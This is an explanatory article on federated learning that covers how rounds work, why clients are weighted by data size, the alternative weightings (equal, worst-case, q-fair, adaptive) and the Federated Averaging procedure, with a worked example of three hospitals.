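# Federated learning with data-size weights: the optimisation problem, the averaging procedure and the privacy reasons for keeping data local

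## What federated learning is and what happens in one round

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains the model on its own examples and sends only the resulting change to the model back to a central computer. The central computer averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out for the next round.

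A group at Google coined the term "federated learning" in 2016. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, used it for a method for phones and tablets in which "a loose federation of participating devices" trains a model under the coordination of a central server. They called the devices clients. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019) widened the definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Under their definition, a client can be any entity, including a whole hospital or bank, provided that its raw data stay where they are and it sends out only narrow updates intended for immediate aggregation. The definition still requires a central server, so it excludes peer-to-peer schemes in which clients exchange models directly.

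McMahan and colleagues describe the data on phones as often "privacy sensitive, large in quantity, or both". *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that medical records are scattered across health systems, and that cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to pool.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Machine-learning papers often call these numbers weights, but they are different from the weights of an average. A small network that McMahan and colleagues used for recognising handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters. An example is one item of training data, usually an input together with the right answer, such as the words someone has typed so far and the word that came next. The loss measures how far the model's prediction on an example is from the right answer, and training adjusts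 the parameters to make the average loss small.

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the gradient and subtracting a small multiple of it from the parameters. The multiplier is called the learning rate, or step size. Computing the gradient over a large dataset at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples each time. The batch gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient that is right on average if the batch is drawn at random from all the data. In federated learning that condition usually fails, because each client can draw only from its own data.

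### The steps of a round

Kairouz and colleagues break a typical round into five steps.

1. The server selects some clients from among those that are eligible. A phone usually becomes eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so that training neither slows the device nor drains its battery.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own examples. In the usual case the program is SGD, and the client takes one or more local steps, ending with its own altered copy of the model.
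4. Each client returns its update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the parameters it received. The server averages the updates, normally weighting each client by its number of examples. It may drop clients that are slow to answer.
5. The server adds the average to the current model, and the result is the starting point of the next round.

Some descriptions have the clients return whole trained models instead of updates. The result is the same because all the clients in a round start from the same parameters w and the averaging weights sum to one. Averaging the models therefore gives w plus the average of the updates.

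The server selects only a fraction of the clients in each round because, in experiments by McMahan and colleagues, adding more clients beyond a certain point brought diminishing returns. An engineer monitors the training and decides when to stop it. Users see none of the model's predictions during training. Engineers first test the model, often on clients that took no part in the training, and then release it in stages.

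### What changes outside the data centre

Large models are already trained across many machines in data centres, but there one operator holds the whole dataset and can shuffle it, divide it into equal random portions and let any machine read any part. McMahan and colleagues named four properties that distinguish federated learning from this setting.

Federated data are heterogeneous because one person's photos or messages are not a representative sample of everyone's. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, and federated data are non-IID. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, the average loss on any one client's data would equal, in expectation, the average loss on all the data. Without random assignment, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss on all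 the data.

Kairouz and colleagues distinguish several ways in which this happens. Clients may see different answers in different proportions. For example, only some regions produce photographs of kangaroos, and only some groups of people use certain emoji. A single model can in principle serve all of these clients. Clients may also attach different answers to the same input, as when people in two regions would follow the same phrase with different words. No single answer is then right for everyone, so Kairouz and colleagues suggest that some tailoring of the model to each client may be essential.

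The data are also unbalanced, because some people use an app far more than others and so hold many more examples. They are massively distributed too, in that McMahan and colleagues expected a training run to have more clients than the average client has examples. Earlier work on distributed optimisation had assumed the reverse.

The last property is limited communication. In 2017, McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and clients that would join only a few rounds a day. A phone can process its own small dataset quickly, so computation takes very little time compared with communication. The central idea of their procedure, Federated Averaging, is therefore to let a client take several local steps before it reports back.

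The mix of data that the server can reach changes with the time of day, because phones become eligible to take part mostly at night, local time. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of American and British English speakers, whose phones tend to charge at different hours.

### Phones and institutions

The four properties describe federations of phones. A federation of six hospitals has few clients, each with many records and a reliable connection, but its data are still heterogeneous and usually unbalanced. Kairouz and colleagues call a federation of very many personal devices "cross-device" and a federation of a few organisations "cross-silo". The table compares typical figures for both with those for a data centre.

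| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | machines in one cluster | organisations, or data centres in different regions | phones and other devices |
| Number of clients | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Access to the data | any machine can read any part | each client reads only its own | each client reads only its own |
| Availability | almost always | almost always | a fraction at any one time |
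| Failures | few | few | 5% or more of the clients in a round |
| Participation | can join every round | can join every round | probably one round per training task |
| Main bottleneck | usually computation | computation or communication | often communication |

The best-documented cross-device case is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues count it among the earliest adopters of federated learning at Google (*Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). Gboard uses language models trained across phones to suggest the next word, complete phrases as the user types and re-rank candidate words (*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, 2023).

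One training run for a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that 35.5 million phones were available at some point in that time, but only 8.5 million contributed. Some 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and another 6.5 million received work but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be selected. The rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so contributing phones took part a little more than twice on average, while about three quarters of the available phones had no influence on the model.

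That run used Google's earlier system. In a newer one, already in production for Gboard, phones encrypt and upload their training examples, and Google's servers do all the training inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that runs code in isolation and can prove to outsiders which code it runs. This falls outside the definition of Kairouz and colleagues, under which raw data never leave the client. Daly and colleagues use a definition that Google researchers proposed in 2024, which is based on the client's control over its data and over the computations that may use them. Gboard used to train on the client, as in the round described above, and the hospital projects below do so now.

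Four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) formed the Cancer AI Alliance to train models on their combined, de-identified patient data. In one of the eight pilot projects that Fred Hutch (2026) lists, researchers want to predict which patients whose cancer has spread to the bones would gain most from early radiation. They choose the model's structure using Fred Hutch's own data and send the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it behind its own firewall on roughly 70% of its data and keeps the other 30% for testing. A central location merges the results, and the merged model goes back to the centres for further training.

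Such projects spend much of their effort on permissions and technical infrastructure. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, connected a site in the United Kingdom with one in Thailand. Each institution decides whether to join each project, and only model updates, patient counts, performance figures and logs leave a site. The study used synthetic chest X-rays, so it shows that the software can run across two legal systems but provides little evidence of medical benefit. *OpenFL*, a paper on an open-source software library, describes an older and larger federation that used data from 71 clinical sites around the world to find the boundaries of brain tumours. But most research on federated learning is done in simulation, according to *Real-world federated learning in radiology*.

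In a systematic review of 160 articles, summarised by Garcia-Dias and colleagues, models trained on pooled data were more accurate than federated and similar decentralised models by a median of 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points when both were good enough for clinical use. The decentralised models were more accurate than models trained at a single site, with median gains of 7.6 to 27 points where the single-site model was not good enough for clinical use. Garcia-Dias and colleagues regard the single-site model as the relevant comparison because the law or their contracts often prevent hospitals from pooling records.

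Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions. The federated model caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

Organisations, unlike phones, may also hold different facts about the same people, as when a bank and a shop in the same town have the same customers. Training then needs a different architecture, and data-size weights would not distinguish the parties because each has the same number of examples. Weighting clients by data size suits the more common arrangement, in which clients hold the same kind of record about different people.

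### Three clients and a model with one parameter

The effect of the weights is easiest to follow on a model small enough for arithmetic by hand. Suppose that three hospitals, clients A, B and C, hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Each example is the number of nights that one patient stayed after an operation, and the model is a single number w, its prediction for every patient. The loss on a patient who stayed x nights is (w − x)²/2. If every patient of client k stayed m_k nights, the average loss on that client's data, its local objective, is

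F_k(w) = (w − m_k)²/2.

If the stays vary around an average of m_k instead, F_k gains a constant that does not depend on w, so the gradient does not change. Let m_k be 0 for client A, which does only day surgery, 1 for client B and 4 for client C.

| Client | Examples | m_k | Loss at w = 0 | Loss at w = 1 | Loss at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| B | 300 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
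| C | 600 | 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 0 |

The gradient of F_k is w − m_k, which is zero only at w = m_k. A client that trains alone therefore ends at its own m_k, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. Each value is the best prediction for that client's own patients, but A's and C's are equally bad for each other's patients.

Now run one round. The server sends out w = 2, and each client takes a single local step with a learning rate of 0.5. Client A has gradient 2, moves to 1 and returns an update of −1. Client B has gradient 1, moves to 1.5 and returns −0.5. Client C has gradient −2, moves to 3 and returns +1. With data-size weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average update is

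0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.35,

and the new model is w = 2.35. The loss on C's data falls from 2 to 1.36, while the loss on A's data rises from 2 to 2.76 and on B's from 0.5 to 0.91. Had the server given the three clients equal weights, the same updates would have moved the model the other way, to about 1.83.

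## Choosing the objective: why clients are weighted by data size, and the alternatives

In the example round above, the same three updates moved the model up under data-size weights and down under equal weights. The weights determine which model training moves towards, so an engineer has to choose them before training starts. The usual data-size weights follow from an unstated convention in ordinary machine learning that every example counts once.

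### Where the weights n_k/n come from

Suppose that one operator held all n examples. With f_i(w) for the loss on example i, the average loss to minimise is

f(w) = (1/n) Σ_i f_i(w),

where Σ_i stands for the sum over all the examples. Now spread the same examples over K clients, so that each example sits with exactly one client and client k holds n_k of them. Adding up the losses client by client does not change the total. F_k(w) is the average loss on client k's n_k examples, so those examples contribute n_k F_k(w) to the total, and

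f(w) = (1/n) Σ_k n_k F_k(w) = Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k(w).

McMahan and colleagues took this expression as the objective of federated learning. It only regroups a sum, so it holds however much the clients' data differ. The factor n_k cancels the division by n_k inside F_k, so each example has weight 1/n. Client C in the hospital example has a weight of 0.6 because it holds data on 600 of the 1,000 patients. The weight does not measure data quality, and it is not a payment for taking part, although some reward schemes do use weights that way.

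*A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (2026) contrasts data-size weights, which give each example equal influence, with the main alternative, equal weights, which give each client equal influence. With equal weights, one patient of client A would count for 1/300 of the objective and one patient of client C for 1/1,800.

The same regrouping works for gradients, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

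∇f(w) = Σ_k (n_k/n) ∇F_k(w).

The three hospitals' gradients at w = 2, found earlier, have the weighted sum 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.7. A single operator with all 1,000 records would find an average stay of 2.7 nights and the same gradient, 2 − 2.7 = −0.7. A federated round therefore produces the same model as one step on the pooled data if every client takes part and takes one step on all its examples. Once clients take several local steps, the two models no longer match, and clients that take more steps influence the result more than their weights specify.

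When the server selects only some of the clients, it can apply data-size weights in two ways. It can select clients uniformly at random and weight their updates by n_k, or it can select each client with probability n_k/n and average the updates equally, as *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) does. Using n_k in both the selection and the averaging counts data size twice.

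### Reasons for data-size weights

Data-size weights give the same objective as training on pooled data, which is a familiar target for the engineer and does not depend on how the records are divided among clients. Suppose client C splits into two hospitals with 300 patients each, all of whom stayed 4 nights. The best w stays at 2.7 under data-size weights. Under equal weights it rises from 1.67 to 2.25, so a hospital group could gain influence by registering its sites separately.

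Data-size weights also give the least noisy answer when all clients draw their examples from one distribution. Suppose that the length of stay has variance s² in a population from which all three hospitals take their patients. The average stay at hospital k then has variance s²/n_k as an estimate of the population average, and a combination of the hospitals' averages with weights p_k has variance

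s² Σ_k p_k²/n_k.

The variance is smallest at p_k = n_k/n, where it equals s²/n, or s²/1,000 in the example. Equal weights give s²/600, the same variance as discarding 400 of the 1,000 records.

Departing from data-size weights still weakens the guarantee for new data when the clients' distributions differ. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proved a bound on how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data, for any weights and any mix of client distributions. One term of the bound grows with the square root of the skewness, n Σ_k p_k²/n_k. Skewness equals 1 at data-size weights. In the hospital example, it is 1.67 at equal weights and 10 if all the weight goes to client A.

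### Reasons against them

Mohri and colleagues argued that the objective of federated learning had left open which future cases the model is meant to serve. Weighting clients by data size assumes that the finished model will meet cases in the same proportions as the training examples. In their example, a developer can reach many expensive phones, where 70% of owners are technical users, but only a few cheaper phones, where 5% are. If most phones in the world are of the cheaper kind, a model weighted by the available data will be fitted too heavily to technical users. The amounts of data also depend partly on chance, such as which phones were charging and online.

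More data does not fix such a mismatch. Mohri and colleagues constructed a case with two clients of equal size whose examples all have the same input. The answer is always "1" on client 1, and is "0" and "1" equally often on client 2. Training with data-size weights produces a model that gives "1" a probability of 3/4. Its average loss on client 2, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, is 0.84. A model that gives both answers probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 on each client. The difference between the two models' losses on their worst client is log(2/√3), or about 0.14, and it remains even with unlimited data.

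A large client can also pull the model far from the one that best fits a small client's data. At w = 2.7, the loss is 0.85 on client C's patients and 3.65 on client A's. Client A's loss would be zero if it trained alone.

Finally, a count of examples does not account for their quality, relevance or repetition. If a software fault duplicated every record at client C, its count would rise to 1,200 and the best w to 3.19, although the records would contain no new information about any patient. The server also has to rely on the client to report n_k truthfully, because it usually cannot see the data.

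### Equal weights and known proportions

The simplest alternative gives every client the weight 1/K:

f(w) = (1/K) Σ_k F_k(w).

Equal weighting suits a federation in which each client is a user of the model and all users matter equally. In the example, the best w is (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1.67. Equal weights do not specifically protect the worst-off client. The loss on client C's patients is now 2.72, higher than on any other client's.

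Equal weights make the model closely fit the data of clients with few examples, even though the average loss on so few examples is a poor guide to a client's future cases. In experiments on four datasets, Li and colleagues found that equal weights often gave more even accuracy across clients than their own method on the training data, but less even accuracy on test data. They attributed this to overfitting on clients with very few examples.

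An engineer who knows what proportion of future cases each client will handle can use those proportions as the weights instead. If client A were about to handle half of all operations, B 30% and C 20%, the weights would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the best w would be 1.1. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) addresses the harder and more common case in which the true proportions exist but are unknown.

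### Worst-case weights

Mohri and colleagues proposed to prepare for every possible mixture of clients at once. Their objective, which they call agnostic, is

min over w of max over λ of Σ_k λ_k F_k(w),

where the weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to one. For any given model the worst mixture puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, so the objective amounts to making the highest client loss as small as possible. In the example this happens at w = 2, where clients A and C both have a loss of 2. The corresponding weights are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so client B has no say at all.

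Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the model to lower the weighted loss, as in ordinary gradient descent. The second raises each client's weight in proportion to its current loss, then rescales the weights so that they remain valid. Mohri and colleagues proved that, for convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the average of the models produced during training approaches the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

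They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. One group had doctorates (413 training examples) and the other did not (32,148). Over 50 runs, data-size weights gave an accuracy of 69.6% for people with doctorates and 82.1% overall. Worst-case weights raised the first figure to 71.5% and lowered the second to 80.1%. The trade-off was larger in a language-modelling test. Worst-case weights improved perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 97 to 86 on documents but worsened it from 62.5 to 78.5 on conversations.

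The guarantee is weak when clients have little data, because it is limited by the noise in the smallest client's data. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples, and therefore applies the worst-case objective to groups of clients rather than to individual ones. Mohri and colleagues also recommend groups when there are many clients. Their full method adds a penalty for weights that are far from n_k/n, which an engineer can adjust to move between the worst-case objective and data-size weights.

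One unusual client can change the worst-case answer a lot. If a fourth hospital joined with 10 patients who each stayed 10 nights, the best w would move from 2 to 5 under the worst-case objective, but only from 2.7 to 2.77 under data-size weights.

### Losses raised to a power

Li and colleagues built a family of objectives between these extremes, which they call q-fair federated learning:

f_q(w) = Σ_k p_k/(q + 1) × F_k(w)^(q+1).

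Here p_k is the client's ordinary weight, usually n_k/n, and the engineer chooses q. The gradient of f_q is Σ_k p_k F_k^q ∇F_k, so a client's effective weight is its ordinary weight times its current loss to the power q. With q = 0 the formula reduces to data-size weights. As q grows, the client with the highest loss dominates and the solution approaches that of the worst-case objective. At w = 2.7 and q = 1, the effective shares of the three hospitals are 28%, 33% and 39%, compared with 10%, 30% and 60% by data size. A client's share falls as its loss falls relative to the others'.

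Raising losses to a power changes how steep the objective is, so a learning rate that works for one q may fail for another. Li and colleagues therefore have each client return its update, scaled by F_k^q, and a number that bounds the steepness near the current model. The server divides the sum of the scaled updates by the sum of these numbers. The engineer then has to tune the learning rate only once, at q = 0.

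The table shows where each objective leads in the hospital example.

| Objective | Best w | Loss, A | Loss, B | Loss, C | Average per patient | Average per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-size weights | 2.70 | 3.65 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 1.31 | 1.98 |
| q-fair, q = 1 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.74 |
| q-fair, q = 5 | 2.16 | 2.34 | 0.68 | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Worst case | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
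| Equal weights | 1.67 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 2.72 | 1.84 | 1.44 |

Weighting hospitals by data size gives the lowest average loss per patient, and weighting them equally gives the lowest average loss per hospital, because each method minimises that average.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, q-fair learning helped most on data from 23 road sensors that classify passing vehicles. With q = 5, accuracy on the worst-served tenth of the sensors rose from 43.0% to 69.9%, and average accuracy stayed at about 87%. Equal weights reached only 45.4% on the worst tenth. On a synthetic dataset, q = 1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth from 18.8% to 31.1%, but equal weights did almost as well there (30.0%) with a higher average (82.2% against 79.0%). Raising q to 5 on the same synthetic data cut the average to 67.2% without helping the worst tenth any further. Li and colleagues therefore suggest training several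 models with different values of q and choosing among them on validation data, which clients hold back from training.

### Weights that change during training

A fourth approach lets the server adjust the weights during training. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (Nakai-Kasai and Wadayama, 2026) uses the hypergradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaging weights instead of the model's parameters. The server uses the gap between the model it sent out and the average of the models that came back to estimate the direction in which the loss increases. It then lowers the score of a client whose previous model pointed in that direction and raises the score of a client whose model pointed the other way. Another adjustable factor scales the whole averaged model. The method took the server four times as long as plain averaging, but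 still under a thousandth of a second per round. It needs no extra data, but the server must see each client's model separately.

Nakai-Kasai and Wadayama compared it with data-size weights on three image datasets, each divided among 10 clients with mild or strong differences between them. The learned weights gave higher accuracy in five of the six settings, by 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. Data-size weights did better on photographs of dog breeds when the clients differed mildly, at 88.85% against 88.13%. These results are hard to interpret because the paper reports no spread over repeated runs and because, under the published equations, the learned weights don't start at the data-size weights. Each client's score begins at n_k/n, but a softmax function then flattens the scores, so 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would become weights of about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. Some of the gain may therefore come from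 starting with more equal weights.

Other methods adjust for things the example count leaves out. *FedImp* (Tran, Ta and Tran, 2025) multiplies n_k by a factor that grows with the variety of answers in the client's data. It measures variety by entropy, which is 0 if all the client's examples have the same answer and 1 if every answer is equally common. Compared with Federated Averaging, this cut the number of rounds needed by up to 64% on one image dataset and up to 44% on another. However, it could give too little weight to a client with only one kind of example, which might be the only source of that kind. *FedGA* (Liu, 2025) raises the weights of clients on whose validation data the model is least accurate. It does this only once the inequality between clients, measured by the Gini coefficient, has stopped falling quickly. From then on, the weights depend only on accuracy, not on data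 size.

### Head-to-head comparisons

*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (Baykara, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) treated four public collections of brain recordings as four hospitals. The model classified each two-second stretch of signal as coming from the hour before a seizure or from normal activity between seizures. CHB-MIT, a collection from children and young adults, supplied 77% of the examples. The rest came from adults in Siena, children in a sleep study (NCH) and newborns in Helsinki. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score about 50%.

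| Averaging | All test data | CHB-MIT | Siena | NCH | Helsinki | Mean of the four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-size weights | 80.8 | 89.0 | 58.9 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 62.3 |
| Equal weights | 77.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 65.1 |
| Equal weights, 10,000 random examples per client in each round | 80.0 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 81.7 | 77.1 |

Data-size weights gave the best accuracy on the combined test data and at the largest site. Equal weights did better than data-size weights at the three smaller sites and on the mean accuracy across sites. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on whether each example or each hospital counts equally in the average.

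The third row shows a much larger gain, and the weights probably do not explain most of it. Baykara and colleagues also trained a model on the pooled data, where CHB-MIT has the same 77% share of the influence, and that model reached 91.9% at Helsinki. The data-size objective is therefore compatible with good accuracy for newborns. The federated runs differed in that each client made one full pass over its own data per round, so at equal batch sizes CHB-MIT's client took about 14 times as many local steps as Helsinki's. Drawing 10,000 examples from every client equalised the steps as well as the weights. Of the five subset sizes tested, 10,000 worked best, and with 40,000 the mean of the sites fell back to 72.3%.

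The study also shows that example counts can be arbitrary. Baykara and colleagues cut the recordings into windows that overlapped by up to 95% to balance the two classes. CHB-MIT's 2.76 million examples come from 22 patients and 182 seizures, and Helsinki's 202,000 come from 79 patients and 460 seizures. Weighting by patient count would have given Helsinki 61% of the total weight and CHB-MIT 17%.

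*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of the weights themselves. It tests a more elaborate averaging rule that removes conflicts between clients' updates, and includes equal weights as a control. Each run had 20 clients with different mixtures of classes and different amounts of data, and all of them took part in every round. The equally weighted update was rescaled to the length of the data-size one, so that only its direction differed. On photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pet), equal weights raised test accuracy by 1.37 points and were ahead in all 10 paired runs. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, they raised it by 0.96 points and were ahead in 9 of 10. Equal weights also matched the elaborate rule on CIFAR-10 and beat it on Pets, but neither dataset showed a detectable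 gain for the worst-served client.

The Pets figure may not be reliable, because the training program dropped each client's last incomplete batch and read the data in the same order every round, which left 20.7% of the training images unused. When Gwardys and colleagues restored them, accuracy under data-size weights rose by 6.13 points, and the advantage of the elaborate rule shrank from 0.52 points to 0.07. They did not repeat the equal-weights test with all the data, so it is unknown whether the 1.37-point difference would remain.

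Equal weights performed clearly worse than weights based on case counts in a study of delirium in eleven Austrian hospital networks, *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*. The researchers averaged the hospitals' predictions instead of their models' parameters and measured the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient with delirium above one without it. A plain average scored 0.794. An average weighted by each hospital's number of delirium cases, rather than its total number of patients, scored 0.843, close to the 0.855 of a model trained on pooled data. In *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*, which concerns attacks on hospital networks, weights based on each client's reliability did no better than data-size weights and varied more between runs. Engineers tend to add to n_k/n rather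 than discard it. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, every team in a competition to design weights for brain-tumour models kept it as one term, and most teams added others that change during training.

### Choosing weights by whom the model serves

The weights should depend on the cases the finished model will be used on. If they will come from the clients in roughly the same proportions as the training records, data-size weights minimise the loss on those cases with the least noise. The number of patients or confirmed cases may be a better measure of size than the number of rows. If the future proportions are known to differ, the expected proportions should be the weights. Equal weights suit a federation whose clients will each use the model and have agreed to count equally, provided none has so little data that its average loss is mostly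 noise.

Worst-case weights suit a model that must not fail any group when nobody can predict the mix of groups it will serve. They need a few groups with plenty of data each, and someone has to check that bad records are not the reason one group has the highest loss. If these weights would lower average accuracy too much, q-fair learning with a modest q is a milder option. With weights that adapt during training, the engineer still has to decide whose data to judge the result on. A pooled test set counts examples and so tends to favour data-size weights, while an average over clients tends to favour equal weights. The engineer should choose the test measure before comparing methods, and look at the loss on each client's data as well as the average. If two clients have high losses under every choice of weights, as A and C do between w = 1.67 and w = 2.43, they need separate or adapted models,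 because new weights would only move the error from one to the other.

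## Running Federated Averaging: the procedure, its settings and what the experiments showed

After choosing an objective, the engineer needs to minimise it in as few rounds as possible. McMahan and colleagues built Federated Averaging (FedAvg) from a simpler method, federated SGD (FedSGD), in which each client takes one gradient step per round using all its examples.

### From averaging gradients to averaging models

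In FedSGD, client k computes the gradient of its local objective at the current model w_t and sends the gradient to the server. The server takes one step with learning rate η:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ_k (n_k/n) ∇F_k(w_t).

Each client could instead take the step itself and return the model w^k = w_t − η ∇F_k(w_t). The server would then average the models:

Σ_k (n_k/n) w^k = w_t − η Σ_k (n_k/n) ∇F_k(w_t).

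The results are identical for the same reason that the server can average either updates or models. In the hospital example, with η = 0.5, both change w from 2 to 2.35.

A client with its own copy of the model can take many steps before it sends anything, computing a new gradient at w^k each time. If each hospital takes two steps, client A ends at 0.5, client B at 1.25 and client C at 3.5, and their weighted average is 2.525. FedSGD needs two rounds to reach the same point. The results match exactly only because all three losses have the same curvature and all three clients take the same number of steps. With a neural network the two procedures give different results, because after its first step each client computes gradients at its own model instead of the shared one.

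### The full procedure and its three settings

The server starts from an initial model w_0, usually random, and repeats these steps in every round.

1. Select a random set of C × K clients, or one client if that product is below one, and send them w_t.
2. Wait for the models w^k and example counts n_k to come back.
3. Add up the counts of the clients that answered. Call the total n_S.
4. Set w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k/n_S) w^k, where the sum covers only those clients.

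Each selected client does the following.

1. Divide its n_k examples into batches of B examples.
2. For each batch, compute the average gradient on the batch and subtract η times that gradient from the model.
3. Go through all the batches E times.
4. Return the resulting model.

C is the share of clients in each round, E is the number of passes that a client makes over its data, and B is the batch size. (The letters B and C clash with the names of two of the hospitals, so a hospital always appears below as "client B" or "client C".) The number of local steps in a round is

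u_k = E n_k / B.

McMahan and colleagues write B = ∞ when a client treats its whole dataset as one batch. With B = ∞ and E = 1, FedAvg is exactly FedSGD. The table shows how many steps the three hospitals take under different settings.

| Setting | Client A (100 examples) | Client B (300) | Client C (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1, B = ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E = 1, B = 50 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| E = 5, B = 50 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
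| E = 5, B = 10 | 50 | 150 | 300 |

With any finite batch size that divides the counts, client C takes six times as many steps as client A. The extra steps alone move it further from the shared model, before the server applies any weights. If n_k is not a multiple of B, the last batch of each pass is smaller than the rest, and the program should keep it. Dropping it left a fifth of the pet photographs unused in the comparison by Gwardys and colleagues.

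### Rescaling the weights when some clients are missing

The weights n_k/n sum to one only over all K clients. In the 2017 pseudocode, the server summed the returned models with these weights over all K clients, although only the selected clients had trained. McMahan and colleagues later corrected the formula and added a note that the earlier summation was an error. The corrected version divides n_k by the number of examples in the round instead of by n, as in step 4 above. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, uses the same rescaled weights for FedSGD in its online explanation of the method.

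Suppose that only clients A and B answer in the example round, with the models 1 and 1.5. Under the uncorrected formula, the new model is

0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55,

which is lower than either of the models that went into it. The weights sum to 0.4, so the result is 0.4 times what it should be. The rescaled weights are 100/400 and 300/400, and they give 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.375. In a neural network, the error would shrink every parameter by the same factor, in every round.

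The mistake is harder to notice in a program that averages updates. With updates of −1 and −0.5, unscaled weights give 2 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 1.75. The model moves in the right direction but covers only 40% of the correct distance, so all the engineer sees is slow training.

McMahan and colleagues state that the gradient from a random selection of clients equals, on average, the gradient on all the data. This is exact when every client has the same number of examples. When clients differ in size, rescaling gives a small client a large weight whenever the big ones are absent, so the weights averaged over many rounds are closer to equal than the clients' shares of the data. The table gives each hospital's average weight when the server selects one, two or three hospitals at random and each selected hospital takes one step.

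| Clients per round | Client A | Client B | Client C | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | w = 1.67 |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 51% | w = 2.39 |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 60% | w = 2.70 |

With one client per round, the client's weight is n_k/n_k = 1 however much data it has, so a server using the data-size formula ends up solving the equal-weights problem. The effect is usually negligible when thousands of phones take part in each round, but it matters when a federation of a few hospitals trains with a subset at a time. The server can correct for it by drawing clients with probability n_k/n, with replacement, and averaging their models equally, as described earlier. Alternatively, it can keep the weights n_k/n, apply them to the clients' updates and multiply the sum by K/m, where m is the number of selected clients. For clients A and B, this gives 2 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.625.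 The resulting step is correct on average, but its length varies with which clients are selected.

Neither remedy helps if the clients that answer are not a random selection. If client C never answered, training would settle at 0.75, the average stay at the other two hospitals. *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation* (2022) notes that most theoretical work had assumed idealised participation patterns, such as random selection.

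### Why averaging neural networks can work

Averaging is safe when the loss is convex, because the averaged model's loss is then never higher than the average of the separate models' losses. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the average of two good networks can be useless.

A model with two parameters can show why averaging works better when clients start from the same values. Let the predicted length of stay be a × b instead of a single number w. Client C, whose patients stay 4 nights, could reach a perfect model at a = b = 2 if it started from positive values, or at a = b = −2 if it started from negative ones. The average of these two models has a = b = 0 and predicts 0 nights. If clients B and C instead both start from a = b = 1.5, client B moves to a = b = 1 and client C to a = b = 2. Their average is a = b = 1.5, which predicts 2.25 nights, a compromise between 1 and 4.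 Large networks have many more equivalent solutions, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the predictions unchanged.

McMahan and colleagues tested parameter averaging on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained two small networks on separate random samples of 600 images each for 240 steps, about when the networks began to overfit. They then mixed the networks' parameters in 50 different proportions and measured the loss on the whole training set. The mixtures performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, the equal mixture had a much lower loss than either network alone.

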